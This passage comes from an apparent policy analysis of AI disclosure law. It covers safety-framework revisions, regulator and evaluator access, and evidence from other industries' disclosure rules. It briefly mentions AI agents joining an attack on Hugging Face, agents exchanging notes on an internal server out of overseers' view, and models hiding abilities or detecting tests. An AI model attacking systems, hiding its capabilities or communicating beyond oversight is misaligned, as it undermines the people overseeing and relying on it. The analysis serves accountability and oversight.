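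By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but did not. One is GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The list is preliminary, and a company may argue that one summary covers several related models. Four of IBM's models are on the list, although the company scored 95 on the transparency index. A company can evidently be very open in general and still miss a particular legal duty, or at least disagree with researchers about what the duty covers.

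### Safety frameworks that change quietly

A published safety framework is more relevant to catastrophic risk than a summary of training data. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by weakening those commitments before it breaks them, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered something like who had to act, when, or how firmly the company had promised. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

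For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published such an account. They contained 392 material changes. The accounts gave no sign of 118 of them, and mentioned another 134 only vaguely, for instance by stating that procedural commitments had changed. The share that a reader could not properly identify was therefore:

(118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

| Revision | Material changes | Not properly identified | Not mentioned at all |
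|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |

The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its changes.

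Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If each addition counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to about 48%, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much weaker the frameworks became as a whole. More worryingly, readers could not properly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

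Some of the details that companies removed would matter to a regulator. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company dropped that number in the new version, while describing its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement. Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards from version 3.0 of its policy, and did not mention the removal in its announcement.

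Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes and to check the coding's reliability, and no other person coded them independently. The models often disagreed with his final codes on whether an account identified a change fully or only vaguely, so the 64% figure is less certain than the 30% of changes that companies did not mention at all. Claude also judged Anthropic's own documents, which is another reason for a human to repeat the work, and Zhu has published the data needed to do so.

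He proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, would also reveal the changes. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Existing laws require less. SB 53 requires a company to justify a revision, but the company can comply by explaining its general reasons. The EU's code of practice also requires a list of changes, but a general description may be enough.

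Readers cannot always check a company's list of changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the website that hosted them, so readers have no earlier text to compare with the description.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

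OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Fortune, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high hacking ability "in conjunction with" the ability to act on its own over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report released with the model had clarified it.

Anyone could compare the documents because they were public. That is a success for disclosure, since without a published framework the Midas Project would have had nothing to hold OpenAI to. But the dispute depends on what OpenAI meant by its rule, and OpenAI explained its interpretation in a report on the model the rule was supposed to govern. If that is acceptable, a company can make a vague promise and decide what it means when it wants to release a model.

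If California's attorney general took the case to court, a judge would have to decide whether to hold OpenAI to the original wording or to its later explanation. If the judge agreed with the Midas Project, the ruling would show that OpenAI had released the model without a precaution it had promised, but not that the model was dangerous.

### What regulators can ask

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has more power than California's officials to check what a company's documents say. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most capable models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk.

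The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) describes questions about how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had published no summary of their training data.

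These letters can elicit information that a company would rather keep vague. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Act also allows fines for false or misleading answers. But the company writes the answers, so the AI Office would have to examine models or records itself to find a careful lie.

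Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the letters a necessary first step but said they were not enough on their own to enforce the law. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that an OpenAI report on the RubyGems attack is missing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political support to use it.

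### Evaluators with access to the company

An outside evaluator can test a company's claims directly if the company lets it see enough. Besides catching lies, outside checks can uncover problems that the company does not know about. Anthropic's staff, for example, were collecting records for METR when they found the January break-in, which their own search had missed.

An evaluator's access matters more than whether a transparency report names it. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was enough time to run tests but too little for it to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence. A team that works inside the company for weeks can read monitoring records, question engineers and ask to see the helpful-only version of the model. The AI Office is considering this kind of arrangement. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on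 "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk.

For now, evaluators mostly depend on the company's goodwill. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies allow outside tests before release. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the second version made outside evaluation discretionary, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. Evaluators who may lose access also have a reason to soften their criticism. A law could reduce that pressure by giving a public body the right to choose the evaluator and publish the results.

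### Employees who know what is missing

Employees can notice an omission that neither a regulator nor an evaluator knows to ask about, but they have the most to lose by reporting it. SB 53's special protections leave out contractors as well as engineers who do not work on risk.

The law also narrowly limits what a report can be about. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw agents exchanging notes on an internal server in June 2026 would have had trouble showing that this met the standard. The employee might have had a better case by pointing to a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company had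 broken.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

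The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share material that the company has good reason to protect. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what OpenAI's policies allowed and how the company had treated similar messages before.

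SB 53 might not protect the researchers, even if their account is correct, because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR. Lawmakers could extend it to cover reports to approved outside evaluators. Otherwise, employees who help an evaluator check a company's claims may have less protection than those who report to the authorities.

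Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The office can use what it learns through them to decide which questions to ask in its next letter.

### Whether disclosure has changed conduct

The records contain much less evidence about conduct. Companies published more training-data summaries after fines became possible, but none of the evidence shows that a company chose different data as a result. SB 53's duty to justify revisions has not obviously made those revisions clearer. Zhu found that readers could not properly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

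The clearest change in conduct followed a disclosure about an accident. OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records and tighten its rules for outside testers. But California officials did not think SB 53 required a report on the attack. The episode supports the case for sharing information about incidents, but gives little reason to think routine transparency reports have the same effect.

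The most relevant evidence may be in the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers file with California. These could show whether a company tightened its controls from one quarter to the next or repeated the same text. But the summaries are confidential, and the state's yearly public report on incidents will omit company names, so researchers cannot follow one company's behaviour over time.

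## Disclosure rules in other industries: measured effects

AI disclosure laws are new and cover few companies, so nobody can yet measure whether they make models safer. Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and economists have compared thousands of firms before and after those laws took effect. Several studies found large effects, although the most famous result is now in doubt.

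### Drinking water

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants in the water and any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to every household. Those serving 501 to 9,999 could publish it in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request.

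In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) used data from 1990 to 2003 on 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts to compare large suppliers, which had to mail water quality reports to customers, with smaller ones that did not. Before 1998, the large suppliers violated a standard about once every two years. The mailing requirement cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

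Massachusetts is only one state, so Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, examined 46,900 suppliers across the country between 1990 and 2001. They paired each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one small enough to be exempt, then compared how the two groups changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Before the reports began, suppliers in the first group averaged 0.127 health violations a year. Afterwards their average fell by 0.023, while the average for their exempt partners rose by about 0.016. The difference between the two changes is:

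−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039

That is about 31% of the starting level. After adjusting for size, state and other differences, Baker and colleagues estimated a reduction of around 33%, which lasted at least four years. Some exempt suppliers may have published their reports anyway, in which case the true effect is larger.

Baker and colleagues looked for signs that suppliers had improved one result at the expense of another, and found none. A supplier worried about its report might have added too much disinfectant, which kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer.

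It is less clear why the reports worked. Customers cannot switch to another supplier, and they drink only a tiny fraction of the water they buy. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead suggested that suppliers feared political complaints. They thought it unlikely that suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. The national data suggest the opposite, since the effect did not vary with customers' income or politics, and the evidence that mailing the reports added anything was weak. Baker and colleagues now think suppliers most likely learned to run their plants better, but they had no records from inside the plants to test this.

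The main weakness is that the data record violations, not illness or water purity. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Earlier research had also found signs that suppliers took extra samples to keep the share that tested positive below the legal limit. Checking for this nationally would have meant reading paper files on every supplier, so some of the 33% may reflect extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

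### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspection scores with the sales-tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had made no difference to its revenue. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-related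 illness in Los Angeles by 20%, based on comparisons with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

That estimate was influential. Nearly 30 cities, counties and countries then adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates that *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified. Ho and his co-authors had also accepted the figure, and were designing a trial of grades in Seattle when they noticed how erratic hospital admissions were. They returned to the Californian data and collected records from 1983 to 2009, instead of the original five years.

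The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which struck the south of the state, peaked around 1994, and came mainly from the eggs of a single ranch. Infections were already falling when Los Angeles began grading its restaurants. In 1998 they fell by 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

Ho and his co-authors then ran a placebo test, applying the 2003 method to the other southern counties as if those counties had just introduced grades. A sound method should have shown no effect, but this one showed a drop of about 24%, compared with the 27% they got when they repeated the calculation for Los Angeles. The method also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they were moving in opposite directions. Correcting this reduced the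 estimated drop to about 18% relative to the rest of the state, and to zero relative to the rest of southern California.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, accepted that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in the surrounding counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed time to visit over 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone, so any benefit should have started there and spread slowly. The estimated drop instead appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, which the outbreak explains much better.

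Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on scores and revenue, and customers seem to have used the grades. The higher scores are harder to interpret because, after the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Some kitchens may well have become cleaner, but there is little good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

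Later work on restaurants suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on its format and that voluntary disclosure is incomplete. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores online reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a prominent warning reduced it by another 9%. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to take part, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016).

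### Shareholders, drug trials and surgeons

Investors are better placed than diners to use complicated information. In 1964 Congress required many companies whose shares traded outside the main stock exchanges to give shareholders audited accounts, information before votes, and details of the shares that insiders held and traded. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared these companies with similar, unaffected ones on the main exchanges. Between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of the comparison companies by 11.5% to 22.1%. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that a company had begun to comply.

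Greenstone and colleagues conclude that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. But they could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain was new wealth and how much came at the expense of insiders who had benefited from secrecy. Share prices also do not measure the effects on people who own no shares.

Medical researchers have to disclose their plans as well as their results. When they register a trial, they state in advance which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Otherwise they can measure many outcomes and report the best one. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers check ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

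1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when trial registration had become the norm, only 2 (8%) did. The study had no comparison group of similar unregistered trials from the later period, and ordinary heart care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that some of the earlier successes came from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results.

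Disclosure can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by surgeon and hospital. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. Surgeons had shifted operations towards healthier patients, costs had risen, and sicker patients had done worse. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon may know of risks that the adjustment misses. Suppose the official formula gives a patient a 3% chance of dying, and the surgeon can tell that the real figure is 10%. Refusing to operate protects the surgeon's record, even if the operation is the patient's best chance.

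Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. They followed patients for only a few years after publication, so they could have missed later benefits, such as improvements at weaker hospitals. The study still shows that publishing an accurate measure can make behaviour worse if the people being measured can improve their results by avoiding difficult cases.

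### The case against disclosure and the conditions for success

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against mandated disclosure, calling it a "spectacular failure". A disclosure rule helps consumers only if they read the information, understand it and make a better choice because of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this rarely happens. A person who takes out a loan, sees a doctor and installs software receives far more disclosures than anyone could study, and each new one leaves less attention for the rest. Lawmakers keep adding them because disclosure looks cheap and attracts little opposition, and it can then take the place of a rule that would do more good.

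Ho and colleagues point out that even these critics once treated the Los Angeles grades as an exception, an effective "emblem of simplification". The critics later questioned the 20% figure.

Their argument works best for ordinary consumers. It works less well for the water reports, which apparently changed suppliers' conduct without much help from readers, or for reports to officials who are paid to read them. The worry that disclosure will displace stronger rules is more relevant to AI. California did end up with a disclosure law instead of the stronger SB 1047, but the governor had vetoed that bill a year earlier, so disclosure did not displace it.

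Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They think disclosure works when people can use the information as they make a decision, the measures are comparable, and someone outside the firm checks them. Their model case is the restaurant grades. Diners see the grade at the door and can go elsewhere, every restaurant is graded the same way, and a county inspector assigns the grade.

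These conditions remain sensible without the result on illness, but the other studies complicate them. Violations fell even though water customers could do almost nothing with their reports. Heart patients could choose another surgeon, and the death rates were comparable and official, yet the report cards did harm. It seems to matter at least as much whether a firm can improve its published number without improving anything else. A water supplier can do this to some extent by taking extra samples, and a surgeon can do it by turning patients away.

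### Medicines and nuclear power

Some industries have rules that go well beyond disclosure. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. It can start after 30 days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands, and the company needs the agency's approval before it can sell the drug. The agency also collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, as McKernon and colleagues describe.

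A nuclear power company needs a licence before it can run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then stations its inspectors at the plant. These resident inspectors can enter the control room, watch repairs and read the plant's records without arranging a visit, so they do not depend on the company to report problems.

Both systems rely on features that AI development has only in part:

| | Drug trials | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
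|---|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors must go | Many clinics, but each trial is registered | Fewer than 60 US sites | Few companies, but many data centres |
| What they inspect | Doses, factories, patients' records | Reactors, fuel, control rooms | Weights, test environments, computer logs |
| Ease of copying | Each dose has to be manufactured | Fuel is heavy, radioactive and countable | Anyone with the file can copy it |
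| Agreed measures | Deaths, side effects, blood tests | Temperature, pressure, radiation | No agreed measure of dangerous ability or deception |
| Change over time | The drug stays the same during a trial | Major changes need approval | Training can change a model every day |

The lack of agreed measures is probably the hardest gap to close. A nuclear inspector knows the safe range for a pressure gauge, and reading the gauge does not change how the reactor behaves. An AI inspector may not know whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill, needed more time or detected that it was being tested. Drug regulators face more uncertainty than nuclear inspectors, but they can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not.

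Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens may be a better precedent for AI than reactors. A thief who steals a few cells can grow more, and a thief with one copy of Heron's weights can make others, so counting the material is not enough. The Federal Select Agent Program, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, requires each organisation to tell the government which agents it handles, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure. Officials confirm the answers through inspections and check the backgrounds of key people. A similar programme for model weights would not require anyone to settle how capable a model is, although someone would have to decide which models to cover.

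### What carries over to AI companies

Daniel Ho, who led the restaurant re-analysis, also co-wrote the essay by Guha and colleagues on AI regulation. They ask whether companies can comply with a proposed rule and whether compliance would do much to reduce the harm. Thousands of restaurants complied with disclosure rules and their scores rose, but illness may not have changed at all. AI companies could likewise publish every framework on time without making a catastrophe any less likely.

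The water suppliers offer the most encouraging lesson, since they may have improved because reporting made them pay attention to their own failures. If so, the confidential summaries that AI companies send to California could do some good even if the public never sees them. But water suppliers report against about 90 federal limits on named contaminants, while an AI company largely decides what to assess and what counts as acceptable. It can therefore write a reassuring summary without discovering any problems. The lesson applies to AI only if the law specifies some of what companies must measure.

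Comparable measures are possible for some AI risks. A regulator could require every company to run the same hacking exercises on a helpful-only version of its model, with the same tools and token limit. The scores would still be lower bounds on what the models can do, but officials could compare Heron with its rivals. Deception would be much harder to compare this way.

Pressure from customers and investors will probably do less for AI safety than it did for restaurant hygiene and for shareholders. Diners avoided dirty restaurants because they could get sick. A software company that buys access to Heron has little to fear from someone else using a stolen copy to make a weapon. Investors care about harm the company might have to pay for, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. Investors would have a stronger reason to read the reports if fines and lawsuits could cost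 them more.

Registration, as used in drug trials, is the practice that carries over best to AI. Before testing Heron, the company could register which version it will test, on which tasks, how many attempts it will allow, and which result would trigger extra safeguards. It could not then run ten tests and report only the most flattering one. Registration would also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to state before the test whether high hacking ability was enough to require the safeguards. The method costs little and works for models used only inside the company. However, a company could secretly run the tests before registering them, so an auditor would need to compare the registration dates with the computer logs.

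The harmful side effects may also carry over to AI. Like the surgeons who avoided difficult cases, a company can test only the version of its model that refuses requests, or stop looking for an ability once finding it would hurt its business. Evaluators who know that one more success by the model will delay its release may behave like the inspectors who rounded restaurants up to 90. A law can reduce these incentives by requiring the hardest tests in every case and by letting someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator.

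Resident inspectors could be useful at AI companies now if they concentrated on the company's precautions. They could check that a test environment has no route to the internet, that staff respond to alarms, and that the list of checkpoints matches the files on the servers. This is affordable because there are few frontier developers. The inspectors could not certify that a model was safe, and they would miss copies held elsewhere. Permission in stages, as in drug trials, is harder to apply to AI. A drug company tests the same substance on ten people and then on a thousand, but Heron may have changed substantially between its first ten internal users and its first thousand. Each permission would need to expire after a set amount of further training or a major change in the model's tools.

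Researchers will also struggle to find out whether AI disclosure rules have worked. The water studies covered tens of thousands of suppliers, whose duties depended on clear size limits. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and California, New York and Illinois regulate mostly the same ones. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a rule has worked, and reported near misses may rise after a new law just because companies have started looking for them. Regulators could partly solve this by having companies search several years of old records before a new duty begins, using the same method they will use afterward. Without that baseline, a drop in incidents after 2027 could mislead lawmakers, as the end of the salmonella outbreak did.

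## Court rulings on forced disclosure

A regulator can compare Heron with its rivals only if companies have to report their results, but in the United States a company can ask a court to block a law that requires this. Courts have held that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to stop them from speaking. New Hampshire, for example, could not force drivers to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their licence plates. A company can make a similar complaint if it publishes a report only because a state requires it to.

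### How courts test a disclosure rule

If every challenge to forced disclosure succeeded, the laws requiring tax returns, accident reports and food labels would all be in doubt. Courts therefore apply a stricter or more lenient test depending on what the law makes a company say.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
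| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The interest is compelling, and no less restrictive rule would serve it |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those costs in such ads, because a business has little legitimate interest in withholding accurate information about its terms from customers.

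The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. Unlicensed clinics had to state that they had no licence, in as many as 13 languages. The Court ruled against this requirement too, even though the statement was factual, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the burden on the clinics was too heavy. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

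### Conflict minerals and content moderation

In 2010 Congress required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state, in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on their websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a divided appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement to make that statement but left the duty to investigate in place.

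The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also thought the government was only guessing that the statement would reduce the fighting, and that the wording made companies confess to moral guilt. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, finding it strange that the same information about the same product should face a stricter test in a yearly report than in an advertisement or on a label.

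California lost a similar dispute over social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes the state's law, AB 587, which required large platforms to report how their terms of service define and address categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, along with statistics on flagged posts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that requiring reports on these categories was probably unconstitutional. The judges applied strict scrutiny because a platform could not complete the reports without taking a position on what counts as racism or disinformation. They suggested that California could have asked platforms whether they moderate a category without requiring them to define it.

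A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against another California law, which made online businesses assess whether new features could harm children and report the risks to the state. This assessment resembles an AI company's risk assessment more closely, since the business had to make it before offering the feature. The judges objected that the law made companies give opinions on what is harmful to children, and so act as censors for the state. Heron's maker could try the same argument, because much of what a language model does is produce text. The argument would be more convincing against a required report on offensive answers than against one on whether Heron can break into a power company's network.

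### The climate ruling of November 2026

The most useful precedent for AI is a ruling on two California climate laws. SB 253, which Scott Wiener also wrote, requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

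On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. Companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The rule passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

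The judges thought the remaining requirements, to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to report climate risks, were probably unconstitutional. They considered suppliers' and customers' emissions too remote from the company's own business. They objected to the risk reports because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

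The majority also held that California could pursue its aims in ways that restricted speech less, such as encouraging voluntary reports or limiting emissions directly. This is a problem for those who favour disclosure as a milder option than a ban. A limit on pollution costs a company more than a report does, but it does not force the company to say anything. By the same reasoning, a court might tell California to require safer test environments instead of reports about risk.

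The ruling is preliminary. The trial court must still decide the merits and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. If it can't, the duties that passed the test could be struck down too. Legislators drafting an AI law can reduce this risk by putting factual reports and risk assessments in separate clauses that work independently.

### xAI's case against AB 2013

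The main case about AI itself concerns training data. California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems available to Californians. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering topics such as sources, personal information, intellectual property, processing and the use of synthetic data, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

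xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without payment. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

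Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, the date given in AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta*. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. For instance, it had not shown that its data-cleaning method was distinctive. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI came closest to winning on its speech claim. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

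xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general replied that the summaries help consumers choose between AI models, which he called "classic commercial speech" in the filing that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) summarises. xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* AB 2013 therefore remains in force, but its future is uncertain.

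The climate ruling seems to help California, since a summary of training data describes what the company did to make a product it sells. xAI can reply that investors have a clearer use for emissions figures than chatbot users have for a list of datasets. Many summaries are also vague, which helps both sides a little. A company reveals few secrets by naming Common Crawl, which supports California, but consumers learn little from the name, so it is harder for the state to show that the rule achieves anything.

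### When publishing a secret becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the product's safety. The company objected when the agency was allowed to publish some of that research and use it to assess competitors' products.

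Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing them could be a taking. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after that, because it knew the conditions and chose to apply for permission to sell. For the earlier data, the remedy was compensation, and the Court did not stop the agency from using the data.

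An AI company that gathers data after a disclosure law has passed is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. Its claim is stronger if it built the datasets earlier, or if a state promises confidentiality and then publishes the company's report. But advance notice does not always protect a state. In 2002 another appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, although the companies knew the rule before they filed.

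### Reports that only the regulator sees

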